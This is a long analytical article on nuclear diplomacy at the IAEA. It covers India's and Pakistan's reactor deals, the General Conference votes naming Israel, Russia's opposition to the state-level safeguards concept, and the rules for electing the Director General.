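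India's nuclear capacity grew more slowly than expected. In 2009 India's state power company aimed for 60 gigawatts by 2032, but in December 2011 parliament was told that 14.6 gigawatts by 2021 was more realistic, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in India*. India had about 7 gigawatts in 2021. It has imported uranium from several countries and reactors from Russia, but American companies have not yet built a reactor under the deal.

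In June 2011 the NSG also withdrew part of the exemption by allowing sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology only to parties to the NPT. The Hindu's *NSG all set to up-end India's clean waiver* had described the change beforehand as undoing the exemption India had fought for.

India applied to join the NSG itself in May 2016, and Pakistan applied days later. China has blocked India's application since then, arguing that the group should first agree on how to treat all applicants outside the NPT. This principle is reasonable and resembles Pakistan's demand for general criteria, but it also serves China's interests, because India is its rival and could use membership to veto any future exemption for Pakistan. China gave way in 2008 when it risked being almost alone in its opposition, but in 2016 several other members also had doubts. India is still seeking support one government at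 a time, most recently from Slovakia, according to India Gazette's *Slovakia reaffirms constructive approach for India Nuclear Suppliers Group membership*.

China has sold Pakistan reactors without asking the NSG for an exemption. When it joined the group in 2004, it already had a contract to build at Chashma in Punjab, and it later claimed that this older cooperation covered further units. The United States and others disputed this. Eco-Business' *IAEA nod to China, Pak pact for two new nuclear reactors* reported that two more Chashma units would need the NSG's consent. But the group could not enforce its guidelines against a member, and China built the two reactors.

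Each sale of a Chinese reactor to Pakistan needed a safeguards agreement, and the Board approved agreements in 2006, 2011 and 2017. In March 2026 it unanimously approved another for a fifth unit at Chashma, according to *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) Board of Governors Approves Safeguards Agreement*, from Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Pakistan expects the 1,200-megawatt reactor to start operating by 2030. India did not object to the agreement, just as Pakistan had not called a vote in 2008. In both cases, refusing the agreement would have meant fewer inspections, and the Board had no authority over the sale.

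## General Conference votes on Israel's nuclear programme

Israel, like India, has never joined the NPT. It is widely believed to have nuclear weapons, though it neither confirms nor denies this. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute has estimated its arsenal at 80 warheads, according to L'Orient Today's *Israel's nuclear facilities should be placed under IAEA control, says Qatar*. The Board has never found Israel in non-compliance, so Arab states have taken their complaint to the General Conference. Every IAEA member has a vote there, but resolutions are not binding. The Arab states won a vote in 2009 and lost the next four.

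### What Israel has agreed to

The IAEA inspects Israel under an item-specific agreement in force since 4 April 1975, according to its *Background document prepared by the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2025). Inspectors visit a small US-supplied research reactor at Soreq, near Tel Aviv, but not the larger reactor near Dimona, in the Negev desert, the presumed source of the plutonium in Israel's weapons. France helped build the Dimona reactor without requiring IAEA inspections. American experts went to Dimona several times in the 1960s, but the visits ended in 1969. Historians generally believe that President Richard Nixon agreed that year to stop pressing Israel to join the NPT as long as it neither declared nor tested a weapon.

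The Board could act if Israel diverted material from Soreq, but Israel's activities at Dimona cannot breach a comprehensive safeguards agreement because Israel never signed one. At the 2009 General Conference, Israel's delegate, David Danieli, correctly said that his country had not violated any treaty. Iran's ambassador, Ali Asghar Soltanieh, replied, also correctly, that this was no surprise, since Israel had not joined treaties such as the NPT. Soltanieh also asked the Director General to send a fact-finding mission to Israel and offered to pay for it, according to the IAEA's *Record of the Tenth Meeting* (2009). The agency would have needed Israel's consent to send one.

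### The attack on Osirak

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor before it started operating. Israel said Iraq intended to make plutonium for bombs there. But Iraq belonged to the NPT and had accepted IAEA inspections, so Israel was also declaring that it did not trust the inspectors. Sigvard Eklund, then Director General, replied that Israel had attacked the safeguards system as well as the reactor.

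The Board condemned the raid within days. On 19 June the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned it in Resolution 487, which also called on Israel to place its nuclear facilities under IAEA safeguards. The Council did not invoke its power to impose binding measures, and Israel ignored the call. Other governments still cite the resolution. Iran's delegation did so after the Israeli and American strikes of 2025 and 2026, according to Iran Daily's *US, Israel to blame for war crimes*.

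In September 1981 the General Conference suspended technical assistance to Israel and agreed to consider, a year later, whether to suspend its membership rights. Soltanieh recalled in 2009 that the Conference had declared Israel in violation of the Statute. But the 1981 resolution was a response to the attack on Iraq and did not require Israel to open Dimona to inspectors.

### Rejected credentials and an American walkout

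In 1982 Israel's opponents lacked the two-thirds majority needed to suspend its membership rights. They challenged its credentials instead, the documents that entitle a delegation to take part, because a simple majority can reject them. On 24 September the Conference rejected Israel's credentials by 41 votes to 39.

The American delegation walked out, and the United States suspended its participation in the agency and withheld its contributions, about a quarter of the budget. Congress then made further payments conditional on an assurance that Israel could participate fully. Early in 1983 Hans Blix, who had succeeded Eklund, confirmed that Israel remained a full member, and the United States returned. Later American spending laws have attached a similar condition to voluntary contributions.

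The Conference had rejected South Africa's credentials in 1979, and no large contributor left in protest. South Africa stayed away until apartheid was ending. Many governments saw a difference between a country isolated for its racial laws and one condemned for an air raid, which may partly explain why the two cases ended differently. But the American threat to the budget surely did more to restore Israel's place. The Conference has not rejected Israel's credentials since.

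### Resolutions, then a pause

In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Dimona, gave a British newspaper photographs and details of the weapons work there. The Conference passed resolutions on "Israeli nuclear capabilities and threat" in 1988, 1989 and 1990. In the first, it asked the Director General to study how safeguards could work across the region until Israel agreed to full inspection. The Secretariat's study compared the types of agreement that Middle Eastern states had signed.

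In 1991 the Conference passed another resolution on Israel, by 39 votes to 31 according to Al Jazeera's *Israel pressured on nuclear sites*, and adopted its first separate resolution on applying safeguards in the Middle East as a whole. It has passed a version of the regional resolution every year since.

Arab–Israeli peace talks opened in Madrid that October, and in 1992 the Conference set the Israeli item aside to avoid disturbing them. The IAEA held technical workshops for the region in 1993, 1997 and 1998. In 2000 the Conference asked for a forum on what the Middle East could learn from regions that had already banned nuclear weapons, but governments disagreed about its agenda for so long that it did not meet until November 2011.

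Arab states revived the Israeli item, at first accepting a debate without a vote. When they began to seek a resolution again, Western governments stopped them at each Conference from 2006 to 2008. In 2007 and 2008 they used a "no action" motion, which adjourns the debate before the Conference can vote on the text. Canada's motion in 2008 passed by only 46 votes to 43, with 7 abstentions, according to an American cable published by WikiLeaks (2008).

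### How the Arab states won in 2009

The fullest account of the lobbying in 2009 is another leaked cable, the US Mission in Vienna's *IAEA/GC/Middle East Outcomes* (2009). The American ambassador, Glyn Davies, and his Swedish colleague, Hans Lundborg, who represented the European Union, spent the week negotiating between Egypt and Israel over the regional resolution. They hoped agreement on it would persuade the Arab states to drop the text naming Israel.

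Egypt and Israel reached a deal on 17 September. Egypt gave more prominence to regional peace in the resolution, and Israel agreed to vote against only the paragraph on joining the NPT and to abstain on the resolution as a whole. The paragraph passed by 100 votes to 1 and the resolution by 103 to none. Egypt had promised to be helpful on the other text but said it had no authority to withdraw it. That evening the Arab delegations decided to go ahead with that text. Lebanon's ambassador told Davies the next morning that they had felt "humiliated" by three years of blocked votes. ElBaradei appealed privately to Egypt's foreign minister but failed, and the American mission concluded that Egypt had "betrayed our good will".

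Canada again moved to adjourn the debate, and this time lost by 45 votes to 53, with 15 abstentions. The roll call shows that Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Peru and Uruguay opposed the motion but then abstained on the resolution itself. Had these five supported Canada, the motion would have passed by 50 to 48. The European Union's request for a pause to consult failed on a tie of 49 to 49.

The Conference then adopted the resolution by 49 votes to 45, with 16 abstentions. According to the IAEA's text, the resolution expressed "concern about the Israeli nuclear capabilities" and called on Israel to join the NPT and accept comprehensive safeguards. Russia and China voted in favour, while the United States, the United Kingdom and France voted against. Arab delegates applauded and ululated, but Danieli said Israel would not cooperate in any way.

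### The majority turns

The Arab states have not won since.

| Conference | For | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 49 | 45 | Adopted by 4 votes |
| 2010 | 46 | 51 | Defeated by 5 |
| 2013 | 43 | 51 | Defeated by 8 |
| 2014 | 45 | 58 | Defeated by 13 |
| 2015 | 43 | 61 | Defeated by 18 |

Nurja and Crail report the 2010 result in *IAEA Vote to Press Israel Falls Short*. They call the 2009 resolution the first to succeed, though it was only the first since 1991. Davenport gives the vote counts for 2013 in *IAEA Members Reject Israel Resolution* and for 2014 in *Resolution on Israel Fails at IAEA*.

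The majority changed between the roll calls of 2009 and 2015. Of the 49 countries that supported the resolution in 2009, eleven, including Ghana, Singapore and Thailand, abstained in 2015, and two, the Philippines and Tajikistan, did not vote. None voted against it. Seven new supporters, among them Turkey, only partly replaced those lost.

The opponents kept all 45 of their votes from 2009 and gained 16. Kenya and Uruguay had abstained that year, and the other 14 had not voted, several because they had not yet joined the IAEA. Most were small: five Pacific island states, three African and four Latin American or Caribbean countries, and Liechtenstein and San Marino. The larger membership therefore helped Israel, although Arab states had gone to the General Conference because they expected more support there than on the Board.

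Israel belongs to no regional group, but it has embassies and allies, and it lobbied hard for these votes. In 2015 it tried to persuade Egypt not to proceed with the resolution, according to the Arms Control Association's *Resolution Calling Out Israel Fails* (2015). The news agency JTA reported that Israel also sent diplomats to several countries to seek votes. *PMO statement on results of the IAEA vote* (2015), from the Israeli Prime Minister's Office, described weeks of "combined national effort" led by Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu.

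Oman's delegate complained after the 2015 vote that countries had given in to "pressure and blackmail", according to the IAEA's *Record of the Eighth Meeting* (2016). He offered no evidence, and some governments gave other reasons for their votes. New Zealand agreed with much of the text but had received it too late to study the changes, and said it might vote differently the next year. Brazil and Thailand said they had abstained despite agreeing with the text's main aims. India abstained because it considered parts of the text outside the agency's remit. It also had an interest in keeping the Conference from telling countries to join the NPT.

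### Would naming Israel wreck regional talks?

Western governments argued that a nuclear-weapon-free zone in the Middle East would need Israel's consent, and that Israel would not negotiate with countries that condemned it at every meeting. This argument became more persuasive after May 2010, when the NPT's members agreed to hold a conference in 2012 on such a zone.

Events since then give it little support. Arab states submitted no resolution on Israel in 2011 or 2012, but the organisers of the zone conference postponed it anyway. The Arab states submitted the resolution again in September 2013, and Israel still joined the first of five rounds of talks on the postponed conference the next month, led by the Finnish diplomat Jaakko Laajava. Israel had also attended the IAEA's forum in November 2011, two years after the General Conference passed a resolution naming it. However, the 2013 resolution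 failed, and Israel might have stayed away from Laajava's talks if it had passed.

The talks stopped in 2014 without agreement on an agenda. Danieli blamed certain Arab states, and Egypt blamed the United States for the original postponement. A softer resolution in Vienna would not have settled the underlying disagreement over whether peace or disarmament should come first. Israel wants peace and mutual recognition before it discusses giving up weapons, while Egypt asks how a peace could last if one country kept them.

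In November 2019 the United Nations began holding a yearly conference on creating a Middle East zone free of nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction. Israel has not attended, even though Arab states had by then stopped submitting their draft resolution on its nuclear capabilities to the IAEA General Conference.

### The charge of double standards

Lebanon's ambassador told the 2009 Conference that some countries did all they could to keep Israel's name out of a resolution while accusing others without solid proof. Cuba added that the United States harassed Israel's neighbours over safeguards and gave Israel nuclear assistance.

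Israel replied that several of the sponsors had broken their own commitments. This is a good answer to the comparison with Iran and Syria, which signed comprehensive agreements and hid nuclear work from inspectors. *The IAEA and Israel*, from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, also criticises the Conference for not asking India or Pakistan to join the NPT, although both had tested weapons and belong to the same IAEA region. The omission makes sense if the aim is a Middle Eastern zone, which would not include either country, but is harder to defend if the aim is to bring every country into the treaty.

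The Arab states had the stronger argument over whether their text was redundant. Davies said in 2009 that the Conference had already called on every state in the region to join the NPT, so it did not need to repeat the call for one country. But the United States had abstained on the paragraph making that call the day before, and it abstained again in 2015. The European Union and Japan could make the same argument with more consistency, because they had voted for the paragraph.

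On the afternoon of the 2015 vote, the Conference adopted the regional resolution by 126 votes to none, with 14 abstentions. Of the 61 governments that refused to name Israel, 52 supported the resolution. They agreed that Israel should join the treaty and accept full inspection, as long as the Conference made the same request of the whole region.

Egypt raised a more serious problem in the same debate. It wanted the Conference to show countries that had joined the NPT that they had made the right choice. Those countries had accepted full inspection and the risk of a referral, whereas Israel stayed out of the treaty, built weapons and faced a non-binding resolution that its supporters could usually defeat. Passing the resolutions every year would have done little to change this unequal treatment.

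### No vote since 2015

Arab states did not bring their resolution to a vote in 2016 (Davenport, *IAEA Condemns North Korea's Actions*, 2016). They have kept "Israeli nuclear capabilities" on the agenda, which lets them make speeches without risking another defeat. In September 2023, for example, Qatar used the debate to call for inspections of all Israeli facilities (QNA, *Qatar Calls on Subjecting Israel's Nuclear Facilities to IAEA Safeguards*, 2023).

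In a July 2025 letter, which the IAEA circulated as *Communication received from the Resident Representative of Israel* (2025), Israel confirmed that nobody had submitted a draft resolution in the previous nine years and asked the Arab states to drop the agenda item. Israel also said that a "growing majority" had rejected such drafts in 2010, 2013, 2014 and 2015, but did not mention the resolution the Conference adopted in 2009.

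The widening defeats are a more likely cause of the pause than the relations that the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain and Morocco established with Israel in 2020, because the pause began four years earlier. Those relations may still have weakened Arab interest in a confrontation.

The strikes on Iran did not bring the resolution back. At the September 2025 Conference, three months after the first strikes, Israel (2025) said it had acted to ensure its survival and complained again that the Arab agenda item singled it out. Iran's separate proposal against attacks on nuclear facilities was not put to a vote, but the Conference adopted Egypt's regional resolution with support from 120 countries, according to Gulf Times' *IAEA adopts resolution on safeguards for all nuclear facilities in Middle East*.

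The 2026 Conference, from 14 to 18 September, was more divided. Moshe Edri, the head of Israel's atomic energy commission, said Israel would act against Iran again if it considered this necessary, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израиль на конференции МАГАТЭ* (2026). Iran called for American membership to be suspended, the penalty Israel's opponents had sought in 1982. Iran also won a seat on the General Committee, which helps run the meeting. Its mission said the United States had tried to prevent this, according to Press TV's *Iran wins IAEA General Committee seat* (2026).

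Russia's mission told RIA Novosti that delegates could not agree on any of the Conference's five traditional resolutions, which guide the Secretariat's work on subjects including safeguards and safety (*Генконференция МАГАТЭ в этом году не приняла ни одной из пяти резолюций*, 2026). Xinhua reported that they did adopt Egypt's resolution on the Middle East (*IAEA adopts Egypt-proposed resolution on monitoring nuclear facilities in Middle East*, 2026). There were no reports of a vote that named Israel.

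### Treaty membership and American protection

Israel never accepted safeguards at Dimona, so the site would be closed to inspectors even if Israel had no allies. When the General Conference called for full inspection in a 2009 resolution, Israel refused, and the Board had no breach to report.

American protection of Israel matters more outside the Conference. The United States can veto any attempt by the Security Council to turn the Council's 1981 request into an order. It also has more influence over Israel than any other government, but has not made its support conditional on Israel opening Dimona. In the Conference, the United States has mostly had to persuade other members, like any other government, and in 2009 it failed. The exception was 1982, when it lost a vote and then used its financial contributions to ensure the result did not last.

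US influence is clearer in the response to attacks on inspected facilities. In resolutions of 1985 and 1990, the Conference noted that an armed attack on peaceful nuclear facilities violates international law and the agency's Statute. When Iran sought a new resolution in 2009, American diplomats worked with Chile, Peru, the Philippines and Singapore to divide the developing countries, and the Conference settled for a mild statement by its president.

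The Board's quick condemnation of Israel's raid on Osirak in 1981 also contrasts with its silence after the strikes on Iran. Iran's non-compliance offers a partial explanation, since inspectors had reported no breach by Iraq in 1981. But the United States had supported the Security Council's condemnation of the raid, whereas it took part in the strikes on Iran.

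## Russia's campaign against the state-level concept

Governments also argue about how inspectors choose what to inspect, before the Board has any finding to vote on. The IAEA used to apply the same checks to every nuclear facility of a given type. It now plans most inspections around each country as a whole, a practice it calls the state-level concept. Russia has campaigned against the concept since 2012, although the change hardly affects Russia because the agency inspects only facilities that Russia has listed under its voluntary offer agreement.

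### From facility checklists to whole countries

In the late 1980s the Secretariat drew up criteria that fixed how often inspectors visited each type of facility and what they did there. According to the IAEA's *The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (2013), the criteria were based on the assumption that any state might have everything else it needed to make a bomb. A reactor in a country with no other nuclear industry therefore received the same visits as an identical reactor in Japan.

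This was even-handed, but the criteria covered only what a state had declared, and Iraq passed its inspections while secretly working on enrichment. In the 1990s the agency began to evaluate each country as a whole, and in 2001 it started to use individual plans called state-level approaches. The Secretariat introduced the term "state-level concept" in its safeguards report for 2004. In 2010 it presented a plan to extend the practice to all states, according to *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* by Rockwood, a senior IAEA lawyer until 2013.

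### Planning inspections for one country

The Secretariat begins with path analysis, in which it works out every technically plausible route by which the state could obtain material for a bomb, including routes that combine declared and secret facilities. It ranks the routes, decides what inspectors would need to detect along each one, and chooses measures to detect it. Analysts consider what the state could do and are not supposed to judge its intentions.

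A country whose only nuclear facility is a reactor could remove spent fuel and extract the plutonium in a secret reprocessing plant. Inspectors can check the fuel at the reactor and look for the plant by taking samples at research institutes and reading about the country's research.

Six "state-specific factors" influence the plan:

1. the type of safeguards agreement and the conclusion the IAEA has drawn about the state;
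2. the state's nuclear industry and related technical capabilities;
3. the technical capabilities of the national or regional authority that accounts for nuclear material;
4. the IAEA's ability to use certain measures there, such as remote monitoring or unannounced inspections;
5. the nature and scope of the state's cooperation with the IAEA;
6. the IAEA's experience of applying safeguards in the state.

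The first factor affects the number of inspections most. If a state has both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol, the Secretariat can look for signs of undeclared nuclear work anywhere in the country as well as for diversion of declared material. If it finds neither after enough checking, it draws the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the state remained in peaceful activities, which it reviews every year. NEI Magazine reported that the Secretariat drew this conclusion for 75 states for 2024 and was still evaluating another 61 states with additional protocols.

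Rockwood gives an example of what a state gains. A typical light-water power reactor runs on low-enriched uranium, so the main worry is the plutonium in its spent fuel. If a hidden reprocessing plant might exist, inspectors need to discover missing fuel quickly, so they visit four times a year. Once the IAEA is confident that no such plant exists, one visit a year can be enough, because the state would have to build a plant before it could extract the plutonium. A country with ten such reactors would go from 40 visits a year to 10.

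The agency needs these savings. According to the IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014), the amount of nuclear material under safeguards grew by 14 per cent in the five years before August 2014. The agency's safeguards budget barely grew in that time. But if the agency is wrong about the hidden plant, a state could have almost a year to use the stolen fuel before anyone counted it.

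### The dispute of 2012–2014

Russia attacked the concept at the Board's June 2012 meeting, leaving some of those present in "a state of profound shock", according to *Russia's Safeguards Problem* (Hibbs, 2012). Hibbs, an analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, had spent three months asking diplomats and officials about the dispute and still could not establish exactly what Russia objected to. Argentina and Brazil were also at odds with the Secretariat (Foreign Policy Blogs, 2012). That September, the General Conference asked Director General Yukiya Amano to explain the concept to the Board.

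Amano's first report, in August 2013, was only 11 pages long and promised that the six factors "do not include political or other extraneous considerations". The Board took note of the report in September 2013, a phrase that implies neither approval nor rejection, and many governments asked for more detail. At the General Conference later that month, governments objected to language on the concept, and *VERTIC Paper on the IAEA GC Safeguards Resolution* (2013), a post on Arms Control Law, a legal blog critical of the reform, welcomed the number that did so.

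The Secretariat held six technical meetings with member states and issued a much longer report in August 2014. The Secretariat promised that the concept would create no new rights or obligations and would not substitute for the additional protocol, and that accounting for nuclear material would remain at the core of inspections. It also said that its list of six factors was exhaustive and promised to consult a state before changing how inspectors worked there.

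In September the Board took note of this report too. Delegates at the General Conference then bargained over which assurances to write into the yearly safeguards resolution, and Brazil proposed a paragraph based on the Secretariat's text, according to an IAEA (2014) record. The Conference adopted the resolution by consensus. The main concession to the critics was a sentence requiring "agreement by the State concerned on practical arrangements" for any new measures inspectors would use in the field. This lets a government negotiate how inspectors carry out a measure, but does not give it a veto over the whole plan. The Conference also told the Secretariat to concentrate first on updating its 53 existing state-level approaches.

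### Can tailored inspections be fair?

Russia made its fullest case a month later, at an IAEA symposium in Vienna. In *Statement by the Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*, Berdennikov (2014) argued that the old system left little room for politics because the type of facility and the amount of material determined the inspections. He said the new system could let the agency punish some countries and reward others for "their political loyalty". He considered the factors on cooperation and experience subjective because they depend on the Secretariat's opinion. He also argued that "related technical capabilities" could mean almost anything, and that the list of factors was not really complete because the Secretariat had given only examples of what each one covered.

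Most of the IAEA's examples are facts that a government could check. The examples under cooperation include whether a state issues visas to inspectors and answers questions promptly, and those under experience include power cuts that affect equipment and delays in shipping samples. But the Secretariat has no formula for comparing a late visa with an unanswered question. Russia is right that someone has to use judgement, and that the old criteria required less of it.

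The 53 states that had individual plans in 2014 provide a rough test of whether the Secretariat was rewarding loyalty to Washington. All 53 had an additional protocol and the broader conclusion, and these commitments and inspectors' findings explain the list better than friendship with Washington does. The list includes Japan, Germany and Canada, American allies with large nuclear industries and therefore many routine inspections that could be cut. But it also includes Cuba, Armenia and Uzbekistan, as well as Libya, which the Board had found in non-compliance ten years earlier.

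Hibbs heard that Russia also complained of double standards because the Board had spared South Korea a non-compliance finding while pursuing Iran. This was a reasonable criticism of the Board, but the state-level concept played no part in the decision on South Korea, which governments made after inspectors had reported in detail what the country had done.

Russia's remedy was to give governments more control. In September 2012 it said that the Board should approve the concept. Hibbs had heard no other country take this position. The Secretariat considered planning inspections its own job. Berdennikov replied that nothing prevented the Board or the General Conference from setting the main rules. He was right about their authority, but the more the Board decided about inspections in particular countries, the more political those inspections would become. A vote on general principles would have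 carried less of this risk. Russia could have proposed such a vote at any time, but would have needed a majority to win it.

### Intelligence and the Iranian archive

Berdennikov also warned that intelligence services might try to turn the safeguards department "into their branch". The IAEA receives about 700,000 accounting entries a year from the countries it inspects, and information that one state provides about another is a very small part of what it uses. But such information matters far more in contested cases. Maslov and Ustinov claim that it was the basis for almost all the Board's non-compliance decisions. That is an exaggeration, because Romania and Libya disclosed their own violations and inspectors found the first discrepancies in North Korea themselves.

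The dispute over the agency's use of intelligence from member states predates the state-level concept. In December 1991, after the discoveries in Iraq, Hans Blix proposed a unit of two specialists, reporting directly to him, to assess such intelligence. Western governments supported him. Many developing countries objected that the agency would come to resemble Interpol. The Soviet delegation agreed that inspectors needed new tools but foresaw political and technical problems. In February 1992 the Board reaffirmed the agency's right to additional information, but it did not take up Blix's call for all members to share what they knew or settle how the Secretariat should vet what they provided. The agency nonetheless continued to use such information, including the satellite images of North Korea.

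In the 2014 report, the Secretariat described for the first time how it handles tips. Specialists assess a tip and compare it with other information, then normally ask the state concerned for an explanation. Some tips had turned out to be accurate and others not credible.

The archive that Israel took from Tehran was a harder test of these procedures. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, announced the theft in April 2018 and said Israel had half a ton of documents. In September he complained that the IAEA had not asked Iran "a single question" about them. Amano answered that the agency took no information at face value. In February 2019 inspectors took six samples at a site in the Tehran area, and laboratories found particles of processed uranium that Iran had not declared.

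The Board held a special meeting on 7 November 2019 because Iran had not explained uranium particles that inspectors had found. *Iran on the Boil in the IAEA Boardroom* (Hibbs, 2020) reports that the United States and its European allies backed the Secretariat, China urged it to be "impartial", and Russia opposed treating the matter as urgent. Russia pointed out that the agency had not finished checking several other countries' declarations, and that nobody had called special meetings about them. The comparison is weak because unfinished evaluations are routine, whereas Iran had failed to account for uranium.

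Iran told the IAEA in March 2020 that papers based on "fabricated information" from intelligence services gave the agency no right to demand access. Maslov and Ustinov leave open whether the archive is genuine. Its authenticity mattered less after the laboratory results, because the uranium needed an explanation even if some of the documents were false. Israel had still influenced where the agency looked. A country whose enemies have good spies is likely to face more questions than one that has hidden just as much but attracts less attention. This bias is a problem, but the agency would not become fairer by ignoring a tip it could check.

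Berdennikov wanted the Secretariat to disclose the source of outside information and to use information from third parties only if they supplied it officially and openly. Few governments would share intelligence on those terms, and the accused state could empty a site before inspectors arrived. Maslov and Ustinov propose a milder rule, under which the Secretariat would use such information only if it was ready to defend it in open discussion with member states. This would be reasonable for the agency's final conclusions, but they also want it to apply to the planning of inspections, where secrecy matters most.

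Russia has itself given the IAEA intelligence. *IAEA Safeguards Development and Russia's National Interest* (Hibbs, 2014) reports that in the early 1990s Russia told the agency about nuclear weapons work in South Africa. In 2002 it gave the agency information supporting the view that Iraq had not restarted its weapons programme. The Iraq case is a good argument for accepting intelligence from several governments, because one country's information can correct another's.

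### The duty to look for undeclared material

Some governments used the dispute to make a more radical claim. They said the IAEA could only check whether a declaration was complete if the state had an additional protocol, or that inspectors could follow up signs of secret work but not search for them. If this were true, a country without a protocol could refuse to discuss anything it had left out of its declaration.

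Rockwood argues that this duty comes from the comprehensive safeguards agreement itself. Paragraph 2 of the model text gives the agency "the right and the obligation" to ensure that safeguards cover all nuclear material in peaceful use. During the negotiations, the other drafters rejected South Africa's proposal to limit inspections to material that the state had reported. In September 1991, the Board asked Blix to verify the "correctness and completeness" of South Africa's declaration. The Board confirmed the general principle in 1992, applied it to North Korea in 1993, and repeated it in 1995, two years before the model protocol existed.

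The critics answered that some of these decisions concerned single countries and others were only summaries by the Board's Chair. Rockwood replies that comprehensive agreements are the same in substance, and that the Board had also used a Chair's summary to report Romania to the Security Council. Her argument is much stronger, because a government could hardly accept the demands on South Africa and North Korea and then deny that the same text allowed them elsewhere.

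Russia did not go as far as these critics. Maslov and Ustinov accept that the Board confirmed the duty in 1992, and Hibbs observed in 2020 that Russia had not explicitly challenged the agency's legal authority. Berdennikov wanted a special procedure for countries without a protocol. If the Secretariat was not satisfied with a state's explanation, it would have to take the matter to the Board for a decision instead of investigating indefinitely. This would protect states from endless questions, but it would also let a majority of governments stop an investigation before inspectors had finished. Rockwood's legal history does not settle whether the procedure would be wise.

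### Why Russia took up the cause

Hibbs's contacts told him in 2012 that Russia had no objection to the concept being used in Russia, so it was not defending its own facilities. Its worries about intelligence date back to the Soviet statement of 1991, and other governments shared some of them. But Rockwood recalls that Russia had supported the earlier reforms, and it did not seriously challenge the state-level concept for years after the Secretariat introduced the term. The 2010 plan to extend the concept to all states partly explains the delay, because it would bring in countries that had not accepted a protocol.

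Two events shortly before June 2012 explain the timing better. In June 2011 the Board referred Syria to the Security Council over Russia's opposition. That November Amano published an annex on Iran's suspected weapons research that drew partly on intelligence from member states, and Russia complained about it repeatedly. Both countries were Russian partners. In 2019 Russia's ambassador, Mikhail Ulyanov, was still describing as "shameful" the agency's conclusion that Syria had "very likely" built a reactor. Disclosures by the new Syrian government supported that conclusion seven years later.

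Most of those Hibbs questioned in 2012 thought the real issue was Russia's relationship with the United States. They mentioned the American withdrawal from a missile defence treaty, the war in Libya, and the fear that the United States would use IAEA findings to justify an attack. Russian diplomats also knew that former employees of American government laboratories and agencies had done much to shape the reform. In a speech in July 2012, President Vladimir Putin told his ambassadors to defend Russian interests more vigorously and referred to Libya, Syria and Iran. The speech may have encouraged the campaign but did not start it, since Russia had already shocked the Board in June.

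Russia most likely began the campaign to protect Syria and Iran. It also distrusted Washington, which made it more willing to see the cases against the two countries as American pressure, so these motives are hard to separate. Principle alone is a weaker explanation, because Russia had given the agency intelligence when this suited its interests.

### How far the campaign got

According to an NTI paper, the Secretariat finished updating the 53 existing plans in 2016 and was writing plans for other countries. By the end of 2019, about 130 states had a state-level approach, and most countries with comprehensive agreements now have one.

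In 2018 Russia tried to limit the concept's wider use by proposing its own safeguards resolution at the General Conference. Ford, then a senior State Department official, said in *The Challenge and the Potential of U.S.-Russian Nonproliferation Cooperation* (2018) that other members had resisted. He claimed that Russia's campaign would "blind and hobble" inspectors if it succeeded. That was a fair description of what a ban on confidential intelligence would do, but not of Russia's requests for clearer rules. An IAEA report records that the Board passed a resolution in November 2024 asking for an assessment of Iran "based on all information available". Russia opposed the resolution.

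Russia had the most success in 2013 and 2014, when many other governments shared its doubts and the General Conference was looking for consensus. It won assurances and a say for inspected states. But the Secretariat could continue without a vote, so Russia needed a majority to stop it and never found one. Its permanent seat on the Security Council did not help in a dispute over how inspectors plan their work.

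The dispute over the state-level concept has continued, while most of the cooperation that might have resolved it has ended. *Dimming Prospects for U.S.-Russia Nonproliferation Cooperation* (Dalton, Hibbs and colleagues, 2024) described American and Russian policies on Iran and North Korea as diverging since the invasion of Ukraine. In a statement published in May 2025 by its Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Russia said the safeguards reform still caused it "serious concerns". Russia was also still waiting for a comprehensive report on the concept, eleven years after the Secretariat's second attempt to provide one.

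A year later, at the NPT's review conference in New York, Russia opened its statement on safeguards by condemning the American and Israeli attacks on inspected sites in Iran. It is easier to win support for this complaint. The European Leadership Network's *P5 perspectives on the 2026 NPT Review Conference* suggests that Russia may also find a more receptive audience when it discusses the Russian-occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant. The attacks strengthen Russia's charge that Western governments apply the rules selectively, but they are not evidence that the IAEA plans its inspections unfairly.

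## Contested elections of the Director General

The Secretariat could keep using the state-level concept without a vote because the Director General, not the Board, runs the inspections. Governments therefore care a good deal about who gets the job. Six people have held it since 1957, and the Soviet Union, the United States and Russia each tried and failed to keep one of them out.

### Twelve votes can block a candidate

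Under Article VII of the Statute, the Board appoints the Director General for four years with the approval of the General Conference. The Conference has approved every choice so far, so the Board's 35 governors, who vote in secret, in effect decide the contest.

A candidate needs two-thirds of the votes cast, which is 24 if every member votes. Twelve votes, just over a third of the Board, can block any candidate. No state has a veto, so even a permanent member of the Security Council needs eleven others to block a candidate. Abstentions do not count, as in other Board votes, according to *IAEA/March Board* (2009), a leaked cable from the US Mission in Vienna. If one member abstains, 23 votes are therefore enough to win.

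*The IAEA* (Rauf 2019) describes the procedure. Members first seek a consensus through informal straw polls. If they find none, they hold formal ballots, dropping the candidate with the fewest votes after each round until two remain. They then hold up to three ballots between these two. If neither reaches two-thirds, a simple majority picks a "leading candidate", and the Board votes yes or no on that candidate alone. If that vote fails, the Board votes yes or no on the rival. If both fail, nominations reopen.

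Rauf objects to the separate vote on a leading candidate because it lets governments bargain for the last one or two votes. He warns of promised jobs, loans between governments and all-expenses-paid "technical visits", but does not accuse anyone by name.

### From Cole to ElBaradei

Sterling Cole, an American congressman who had chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, served one term as the first Director General. The Soviet Union preferred someone from a neutral country but did not block his appointment.

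In 1961 Sigvard Eklund, a physicist from neutral Sweden, became Director General. The Soviet Union still objected, because it wanted a candidate from the developing world and regarded Eklund as the West's choice. Eight votes on the 23-member Board would have denied him the required two-thirds majority, but the Soviet Union could not gather that many. Its hostility faded, and Eklund stayed in the post for twenty years.

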